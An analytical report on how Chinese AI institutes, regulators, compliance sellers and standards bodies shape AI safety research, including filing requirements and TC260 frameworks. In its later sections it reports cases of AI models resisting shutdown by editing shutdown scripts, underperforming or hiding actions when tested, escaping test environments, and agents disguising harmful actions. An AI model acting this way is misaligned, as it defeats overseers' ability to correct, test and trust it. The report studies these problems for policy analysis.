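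A team of forty with its own computing cluster would appear in the annual work plan and the budget, both of which the board reviews. Even without objecting to the topic, the board could approve the team but halve its computing budget, and the researchers may then have to experiment on small models and guess how large ones behave. Article 7 would not help them much, because it gives the freedom to choose topics to the institute, which the board governs. The article is more useful against an outside official who wants to dictate a project.

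The sponsor can also use Article 3, which directs it to keep the institute from becoming too general and to "prevent expansion into other fields". A sponsor who disliked the new team could cite the article to argue that an industrial AI laboratory should not study hypothetical future systems. The same article could protect safety research at an institute created for that purpose, such as Beijing-AISI, which Beijing's government founded, because a profitable chatbot business there would count as expansion into another field.

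A sponsor's most practical way to end a safety programme is to replace the director, provided that it can win the board's support. A new director can let the programme shrink by not replacing the people who leave. This is easier than dissolving the whole laboratory, which would be excessive for ending one programme.

A scientist worried about severe risks might start with the advisory committee, the only body in the chain with ethics in its remit, but the committee only advises. The Party organisation has no listed power over research topics either, though "political guidance" is broad enough to cover them. Its influence could help some safety research and hurt other kinds. A Party secretary would have little reason to oppose work on a danger that China's leader has named in a speech, but could reasonably worry about a study of how political filters make a model mislead its users.

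These are formal powers. The Opinions encourage institutes to disclose annual reports and other important matters but do not require them to, so a board could drop a safety programme without outsiders hearing of it.

### How local governments influence priorities

Local governments can also shape an institute's agenda without a vote on the board. According to Conlé, joint innovation platforms in Guangdong give institutes access to public resources and also let the local government influence the institutes' priorities.

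The process starts with industrial policy, as officials use the central government's guidelines to decide which local industries to expand and which to consolidate. They rely on their knowledge of local firms and on expert reports that map the "industry chain", from suppliers to final customers, and the "technology chain", the sequence of technologies that go into a product. A platform then brings together support for a chosen area, including project funding, recruitment programmes and finance for start-ups. The institute's managers combine several platforms into a business that lets the institute grow, sometimes by investing in start-ups itself. By then the institute has been built around the city's plan, so its managers don't need to be ordered to follow it.

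Conlé does not discuss AI safety, and many of his examples come from manufacturing, so applying his account to AI laboratories takes some guesswork. A map of the AI industry chain would run from chips and data through models to applications. Safety testing clearly belongs on it, but officials would have to deliberately add research on loss of control.

Regional leaders' own careers give them little reason to promote frontier risk research. In notes from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, published through the Asia Society, an American non-profit, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that these leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). A company that sells compliance tests helps with the first three, and content safety helps with social stability. Frontier risk research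 would count mainly as innovation.

Beijing and Shanghai may be partial exceptions. Both cities host institutions that deal with foreign governments and scientists, so a laboratory with an international reputation is more valuable to them than to a manufacturing town.

### How scientists built a national network

Scientists also try to influence the state. Their most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted publicly on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

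Four people stand out in their account. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, one of which called for AI to always remain under human control. Yi Zeng, the director of Beijing-AISI, has warned the UN Security Council about extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, brought diplomatic experience and became the association's public champion.

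Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit that China attended. Some of China's leading AI thinkers then wanted a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024 Chinese panellists at a BAAI conference spoke warmly of the idea. A month later the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai opened institutes and put up websites, apparently hoping to become the national body. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later showed a similar name on a slide at the United Nations, but months passed without an official decision.

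When the international network of AI safety institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten founding members and China was not among them, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China had no institute to represent it. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or Chinese officials had moved too slowly.

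The solution was to make several institutions the counterpart at once. The association has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry

Beijing-AISI is not on the list, although Zeng takes part through his post at the Institute of Automation. CCID is a surprising choice because it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle coordination, as it does for industry associations, or represent the interests of industrial development in a group otherwise focused on safety.

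Each member of the network keeps its own leadership and research programme. Setting it up as a network meant that the government did not have to choose among institutions with competing claims, and it gave foreign counterparts a single point of contact. The network's address and phone number are Tsinghua's. Its Chinese name includes the word for "network" and puts "development" before "safety", while its official English name puts "safety" first.

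As of June 2025, the association had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The British and American institutes tested advanced models themselves, whereas in China any testing fell to members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association also had no known power over its members' budgets or plans, so it could not tell a laboratory what to study. Singer and colleagues expected its influence to come mainly from the extra political standing it gave the experts and institutions involved.

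### What changed by late 2026

The association became more active domestically. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). It also reissued the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, adding slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was not among the signatories of the second.

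That October, Singer and colleagues reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. But the association still lacked dedicated staff and a budget, and they described it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

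By July 2026 the association was holding technical meetings. A closed-door session in Shanghai drew more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models and named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director also chairs a national standards group on AI safety, presented a scheme for grading how well organisations manage safety. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the same eight members and says the association will advance research on safety evaluation while "representing China" abroad. The document doesn't mention any testing staff or authority over companies.

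Paul Triolo, another of the analysts in Shanghai that month, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. In his contribution to the notes by Graylin and colleagues, he describes a distributed system in which laboratories, universities and standards bodies each do part of the job. He adds that even Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, has no publicly known legal power to demand a company's model before release.

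The government's language changed more than the association did. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged the same risk. That month, the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November, the planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

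### Severe risks on the agenda, or a seat at the table

One explanation is that a small group of scientists persuaded the state to take severe risks seriously. They had the access to do it and began early. Xue's committee was writing about human control of AI in 2021, two years before the summit in Britain. Two months after the association's launch, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary cited "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated that list almost word for word in July 2026 and added that AI must always remain under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo's group that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me".

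The similar wording suggests influence but doesn't show who influenced whom. Officials had called for "controllable" AI for years, often meaning that China should control its own technology. By 2026 they also had other reasons for alarm. 凤凰网 presents the November announcement as a response to a run of incidents abroad, including one in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers during testing. Those incidents may explain why so many agencies spoke up in the autumn of 2026, but not the Politburo's language in April 2025. MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, collected the statements in its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo leaves out evidence of indifference.

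Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo, had the impression that regulators still cared mostly about information control and that company laboratories treated safety as a compliance obligation. He found loss of control largely absent from the companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. A large state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk in a report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

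This supports the other explanation, that the government backs these scientists mainly because it wants to take part in international talks. The association's design fits this explanation well. It appeared after China had missed the first meeting of the international network, it made its debut in Paris, and its early website was only in English. Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists' own concern is genuine, but they also think this is the main reason for the government's support. Xi's speech had a diplomatic purpose too. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, described it as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

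The diplomatic explanation fits what the government has built better. If the main aim had been to control dangerous models at home, someone should by now have had the staff, money and legal power to test them before release. The persuasion explanation has become more plausible since 2025, because warnings about loss of control now come from the top leader and the regulator as well as from professors. The planning agency's promises could turn those warnings into domestic policy. The agency also wants developers to disclose safety risks and incidents, but it has promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to lighten the burden on companies. It is still unclear how much of the new law and standards will deal with severe risks.

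Even a purely diplomatic motive could change what the institutes study. Foreign safety institutes are more likely to want results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control than tests of whether a chatbot slanders the Communist Party, so a laboratory that hopes to be a credible partner has a reason to produce such results. A director can make that argument to a board that would otherwise see no customer for the work. The argument became stronger in September 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

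Diplomacy is an unreliable source of support for this research, however. In March 2025, a month after the association's launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with American organisations. Diplomacy also favours work that can be shown to visitors, such as benchmarks and proposals for shared standards. A delegation would have much less to present from a ten-year study of how people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

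## How Chinese regulation creates a market for compliance products

Companies that want to launch a chatbot in China pay for safety work because the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must first accept their generative AI filing. In 2023 the regulator kept Chinese companies from launching their models for about six months while officials wrote the rules, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode about AI safety in China from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Foreign delegations may admire a laboratory's work on loss of control, but they seldom pay for it.

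### What a provider has to submit

The filing applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most chatbots. Guangzhou's industry bureau describes two routes in its guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company that runs its own model completes the full filing, which includes a safety assessment report. A company whose app directly calls a model that has already passed only has to register and doesn't need the report.

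*Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an investigation of the market by the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that a five-person start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. This is true if the start-up has its own model, and probably also if it has retrained someone else's, but a team that only connects its app to Alibaba's Qwen model has to do less to comply.

For the full filing, a company gets a form from its provincial internet office, tests its own model, and submits the results and test accounts. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model themselves. If they approve it, the national regulator repeats both steps before issuing a filing number. A company that fails can revise its documents or its model and try again. The safety assessment report is more than 100 pages long, according to ChinaTalk, and one filing agent warned that the paperwork in some industries could exceed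 500 pages.

The test materials follow *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

| Material | Minimum size | Update | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for prohibited content | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90 percent acceptable answers, from a sample of 1,000 or more |
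| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95 percent refused, from a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | At most 5 percent refused, from a sample of 300 or more |

The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other topics, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. It can't rely on a filter either, because the 90 percent mark applies to the model's unfiltered output. Officials in Guangzhou ask for one test account with the provider's extra moderation and one without, so they can compare the two. Providers therefore need training data and retraining as well as word lists, which gives sellers more to offer.

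ChinaTalk's figure of 10,000 blocked terms matches the standard, but the list has to cover 17 kinds of risk. The article gives 31, which is the number for the main question bank. ChinaTalk also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of banks with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, at least six times the standard's combined minimum of 3,000. Either companies prepare more than they need to, or officials expect more than the published figures, which come from an appendix marked "for reference".

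The 31 risks start with eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine kinds of discrimination follow, then commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list doesn't mention loss of control, or help with weapons or cyberattacks. A provider could put questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require this.

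Even then, the pass marks could hide the result, because they apply to the whole sample. Suppose a provider had the minimum of 20 refusal questions on terrorism and used them all to test for help with chemical weapons, and the model helped every time. A random sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would contain about 12 of those questions. If the model refused all the others, its refusal rate would be 96 percent and it would pass.

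### How many companies file, and what they pay

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing and 955 apps had registered, for a total of 2,200, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ChinaTalk reports a much higher count of more than 6,000 filings.

The larger figure probably includes algorithm filings, an older requirement that also covers recommendation systems and synthetic media. The law firm Han Kun describes those rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), and ChinaTalk credits Alibaba with 67 "products and algorithms". Since Alibaba alone has 67 entries, the list can't contain 6,000 different companies, although the article suggests at one point that it does. The better figure for the market in safety assessment reports is 1,245.

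Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Companies completed 446 filings and 330 registrations in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting MLex's year-end totals from the October count gives 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026. More companies are building on models that have already passed, which lets them skip the most expensive document.

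A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had retrained Qwen and asked sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, what they charged for help with a filing. Quotes for a full filing ranged from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected a review of about four months and offered a refund if the filing failed. Others offered to keep revising until it passed. These quotes were negotiable and made to an invented customer, so they show advertised prices rather than what companies usually pay.

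Neither the standard nor the Guangzhou guide requires a company to hire an agent, and some cities now make it easier for companies to do all the work themselves. Beijing gives filers "one-on-one" guidance and says the average filing time there has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). ChinaTalk says filing typically takes two to five months, and up to a year for a company that has to start again. For a small company with little cash, the delay could easily cost more than hiring an agent.

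A successful filing can also bring in money. ChinaTalk found that many cities and districts require it for one-off rewards, refunds of research costs, cheap computing or vouchers for using models. Some advertised sums reach millions of yuan, and a reward of 300,000 yuan would be almost four times the highest quote. But many schemes also require local incorporation or a minimum model size, and some make companies compete for the money.

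The subsidies may do little for safety research, even when they repay the cost of filing. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization offers vouchers in 2026 for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. The computing voucher can help pay for training a model, but it explicitly excludes *anquan* services, so a company can't use it to secure the model.

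### From filing agents to cloud companies

The agents on Taobao mostly sell paperwork. Others work on the chatbot itself, much as a tutor prepares a pupil for an exam, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Some agents serve foreign companies. One, AppInChina, warns that the filing can affect where a product runs, how its data flows and which Chinese company operates it (Sabio, *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*).

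Security companies sell compliance testing for AI models. Chaitin's *AIGC Security Assessment Services* advertises automated tools that ask a model large batches of questions about prohibited content. Baidu, ByteDance and the internet company NetEase have similar products, which according to ChinaTalk often grew out of their existing cybersecurity business.

Cloud companies sell filters that run whenever a chatbot is in use. Alibaba Cloud's AI Guardrails checks both what users type and what the model answers. Content compliance checks are on by default, but customers have to switch on detection of prompt attacks, which are messages written to trick a model into breaking its rules (Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*). These defaults suit customers who are mainly concerned with satisfying the regulator.

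These filters can bring in more money than the filing. In one of the company's price lists, *检测Agent计费方案*, customisable checks start at 20 yuan per 10,000 units, and each check uses at least one unit. Checking every question and answer for a chatbot with 100,000 exchanges a day would cost about 146,000 yuan a year, nearly twice the highest quote for a filing.

RealAI and BotSmart offer a fuller service. RealAI helps with filings on request, and also markets content filtering, monitoring after launch, and attacks on a customer's model to find weaknesses. ChinaTalk reports that RealAI also works on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and on loss of control. BotSmart helps with filings, tests models for "ideological alignment", and uses its own model to grade other models' answers. Both firms have unrelated businesses as well. BotSmart, for instance, sells a pen that translates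 text. Neither firm's income from safety is public, and both declined to tell ChinaTalk how many customers they had.

In a white paper that ChinaTalk quotes, BotSmart cites unnamed "industry data" that put China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 113 billion for 2025 and 242 billion for 2028. The 22.3 percent annual growth rate it gives is inconsistent with that forecast, because at that rate 89 billion would grow to only about 199 billion by 2028.

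Filings account for almost none of BotSmart's 89 billion yuan figure. Companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024. If an agent had charged 80,000 yuan for each, the total would have been about 24 million yuan, less than a three-thousandth of that figure. Filters, monitoring and large companies' own contracts would add to the total, but BotSmart's figure must either include a lot of ordinary security spending or be far too high. BotSmart also has an interest in a big number because it sells to this market. ChinaTalk's writer is sceptical too, partly because the forecast assumes that regulation will keep growing.

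### Where hybrid institutes come in

ChinaTalk's article names none of the five institutes as sellers, but it isn't a register of contracts, so an institute or one of its spin-offs could supply the market without being named. The documented links between the institutes and the market are mostly indirect.

The closest link between these institutes and the compliance market is Beijing-AISI's listing of RealAI as a partner. Their joint work is undocumented and could as easily concern loss of control over AI as tools for regulatory filings. Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a joint paper with ByteDance on SafeSci, a safety test for models used in science, but the paper isn't evidence that either supplies the other.

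Several sellers of compliance products helped write the standard their customers depend on. The listed drafters include RealAI, NetEase, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, as well as Tsinghua and Peking universities. The list also includes a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, but doesn't show whether it is connected to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The similar name is not enough to count the laboratory as a drafter.

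The institutes also publish tests that companies could use to prepare for filing. BAAI's FlagEval checks for output that is "harmful to the national image", and one of the standard's 31 risks is content "harming the national image". The similar wording makes it more likely that such test items were written for compliance, although both documents may have taken the phrase from older censorship rules. No source shows a company using FlagEval for its filing.

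AgentDoG is the clearest case among guardrails. Shanghai AI Laboratory built it to monitor AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and has released it openly in three sizes, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A company could build AgentDoG into a product it sells without paying the laboratory, so the market can use an institute's research without giving the institute a reason to do more of it.

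Data may also link the institutes to the compliance market. The China Cyberspace Security Association's expert committee published an officially promoted text corpus, which should attract providers because they have to drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory had seats on that committee, but this doesn't show that either institute supplied the text or that providers use it. No institute is on record as lending researchers to a seller of compliance products.

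Shanghai AI Laboratory would be well placed to go further, since it has the skills to test advanced models. But it also builds models that compete with those of its potential customers, who might hesitate to let it examine their unreleased systems. In the notes by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory's evaluations automatically influence whether the regulator approves a model. If passing its tests doesn't speed up a filing, companies have less reason to pay for them.

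The institutes are buyers in a newer market, for ethics reviews. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they begin. An institute may send the review to an outside service centre instead, and CAICT has said it would explore opening one. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These might include studies of whether a model helps with weapons, in which case frontier risk research would create compliance work.

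### Does the filing narrow research?

Chinese companies must pass tests for content safety but not for loss of control. The argument is that companies therefore buy content-safety testing, and researchers who want their money or attention work on that too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that the standard puts the regime's political security ahead of users' safety. If so, the filing requirement could draw researchers away from ordinary harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, as well as from catastrophic ones.

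Companies' behaviour fits the argument. One Chinese developer signed the voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which include publishing a plan for managing severe risks, and others joined later. By October 2025 none of these companies had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers, although compliance was uneven in other countries too. Over the same period, companies completed hundreds of filings. The Cognitive Revolution's host suggests that another reason for the difference is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own. Even if that is right, companies that wait for the government to define safety will mostly work on the kind of safety it has defined.

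The filing also focuses attention on the chatbot as a finished service. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Testing the service reveals little about what a user could do with a downloaded copy after removing its safeguards, so a researcher who studies that problem has nothing to sell to a company preparing its filing.

The filing did not stop Chinese safety research from growing, however. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese safety papers rose from only a couple in 2023 to 57 by April 2026, and the filing took effect and spread in the years between. The count can't show whether research would have grown faster without the filing, or whether content safety grew faster still. Most of the groups in Concordia AI's data are also at universities, and an institute that depends on contract income could respond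 to the filing quite differently.

Some firms that earn money from compliance also work on deeper risks. According to ChinaTalk, RealAI often publishes high-quality safety papers. The two kinds of work may help each other, as tasks can in Holmström and Milgrom's model, because someone who can trick a chatbot into making political statements can use similar skills to get dangerous instructions out of it. But no figures show that revenue from the filing pays for RealAI's research. Investors may be funding the papers, or the papers may serve mainly to impress customers and recruits.

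NetEase, which also sells content compliance, is better evidence that the skills can transfer. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has said that it uses NetEase's services to test for dangerous capabilities before release, although no rule required it to. One customer is far from a market, though, and ChinaTalk notes that regulators hardly reacted when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of severe risks.

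The filing appears to influence what companies buy, and therefore what sellers build. Its effect on the institutes' research is much less certain, because hardly any of their income from this market is visible.

### What rules for AI agents could change

A bank of questions suits a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. An agent that can send payments or edit files may do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent and contain no blocked words.

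Testing an AI agent requires an environment where it can act. Researchers at Fudan University built one, AutoControl Arena, in which files, databases and tools run as real code while a language model generates the changeable parts, such as conversation. In their tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. A seller's list of 10,000 keywords would not have detected either problem, so a rule requiring this kind of test would benefit the firms and institutes that can build one.

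ChinaTalk's writer expects the regulator to punish companies when their agents do something unacceptable. Companies would then want evidence that their agents are safe, not just documents that satisfy an official. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong makes a similar case for tests that outsiders can repeat, arguing that they would turn safety spending from a cost of doubtful value into an investment.

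In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that proposes eight standards, including one on testing. At a meeting in June, the State Council called for better AI testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this call as preparation for controlling the release of models. According to Concordia AI, the regulator's September warning about loss of control also covered AI and biological risks.

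Standards for AI agents may not bring harder tests. AI Safety in China describes the TC260 report as mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, although it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Regulators have also backed away from requirements that companies would struggle to meet. A draft rule on AI companions, published in December 2025, would have required providers to have a human take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version, four months later, calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. If regulators soften the agent standards in the same way, a provider may be able to meet them with a description of its safeguards, which compliance agents on Taobao already know how to write.

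## How standards and official tests set research priorities

Before a regulator can require tests of AI agents, someone has to decide what the tests should measure. In principle, a risk becomes a research task after a government framework names it, a standard defines it, and a testing body measures it, because developers then need methods to pass the tests.

A model might do worse on purpose when it notices that it is being tested. A framework can mention this problem in one sentence, but a standard has to be more exact. It might limit the gap between the model's score on tasks that look like a test and its score on similar tasks that look like ordinary work. If an assessor ran 200 tasks of each kind, and the model solved 80 percent of the ordinary ones but only 65 percent of the test-like ones, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 tasks of each kind, it easily could be.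 A developer whose model exceeded the limit would have to find the cause and fix it, which would create demand for laboratories that had studied such behaviour.

The numbers and the limit are invented. In China, severe risks have reached the first stage quickly and the later ones slowly.

### Three versions of the framework

TC260, the national committee that drafts most of China's AI safety standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator, which has not rushed to issue new binding AI laws, keeps its influence through these annual updates.

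The framework's first version came out on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework divided risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from its use, as China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) explains. It included the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and described a future system that might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The drafters did not rule this out but went no further, Reuters reported in The Straits Times in September 2026.

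Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence before a system starts to seek power. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the new version also grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A very capable model that a laboratory has not released would score high on intelligence but low on extent of use, so its level would depend on how much weight each factor gets. TC260 was recruiting experts for a national standard on grading AI applications.

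TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some of these dangers have already occurred. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that refused users' instructions to shut down and edited or disabled the shutdown script. Other models deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done once they discovered that they were being tested. Some broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also warns of agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and its preface raises the question of whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control.

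The committee took the cases in the box from industry reports, so here the official text followed research and accidents. The text can still help later researchers, because a scientist who wants to study why models resist shutdown can now show an institute's board that a national committee considers this a problem.

Severe risks remain a small part of the document, whose stated first priority is to promote AI innovation. The Chinese text is about 48 pages long, and nine of those pages are an appendix on managing agents. About one page covers technical measures against a broad category of risks that includes escape from human control as well as effects on society, culture and the environment. Page counts are a crude measure, however, and limits on agents also help people stay in control.

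### From framework to standard

A framework can name a risk without explaining how to test for it, but a standard has to include that explanation. Standards have tended to leave out severe risks that frameworks name.

An early draft of TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. In May 2024 the committee released a first draft of a more authoritative national standard adapted from the requirements, which did not mention long-term risks. In September the committee included weapons and loss of control in its first framework. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, pointed out the contrast and said it was not yet clear how final standards would handle frontier risks. The final national standard leaves out both loss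 of control and help with weapons.

The lack of tests may be one reason, since an assessor could not have checked whether a company had thought properly about long-term dangers. But in September 2025, the same month as the second framework, TC260 also issued guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. These need no pass mark, and they did not explicitly address frontier risks either, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

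Loss of control also lacks an agreed definition. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found none in the Chinese literature on AI. It suggests that the term has two dimensions: a system stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer arguably meets the first description, but only the second comes close to what Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng have warned about.

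In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies jointly issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, according to Reuters. The guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Engineers can already test this, for example by having an agent start to delete the wrong files and timing how long its operator takes to stop it. A quick stop in that test would be weak evidence that an operator could stop a system capable of disabling the stop button.

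In January 2025 TC260 published a blueprint, the AI Safety Standards System 1.0, for turning its first framework into standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* listed frontier risks in technical standards plans among the developments of those months. By spring 2026 the committee had not updated the blueprint to match the second framework, and the third framework followed in September.

The frameworks can affect companies even without a standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second framework as non-binding but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use the third framework as a ruler to measure companies, and that companies that follow it will earn more trust from users (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

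The internet regulator's data and technology support centre helped draft the third framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. It also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Research, another drafting body, who described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

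Wang's list comes close to describing the work that officials would welcome from a hybrid institute, and such an institute could serve as one of Li's third parties. Backdoors and guardrails also bear on severe misuse, since an attacker could use a backdoor to take over a model or get past a weak guardrail to obtain help with a weapon. But Wang did not list tests of whether models deceive their evaluators, although his centre had just helped to write a framework that describes such deception.

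### A working group with a frontier-minded chair

On 20 March 2026, TC260 created a separate working group for AI safety. Until then, the subject had been handled mainly by a group on emerging technologies, which also covered subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own framework for managing frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists four vice-chairs, who come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a national centre that evaluates information technology security.

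At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to explore ways of recognising each other's evaluation results. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities
- the security of services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions
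- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of the six mentions deception, weapons or loss of control. Agent safety and guardrails come closest, and a grading standard could include severe risks at its upper levels. The other three are mainly about products already on the market.

The list is weak evidence that the group rejected Zhou's advice, because TC260 had probably settled most of the list before the group met. The new standards system that the group is supposed to propose will be a better indication of his influence. If it includes a standard for testing deception, with a date and a drafting team, researchers will have a reason to develop the test methods.

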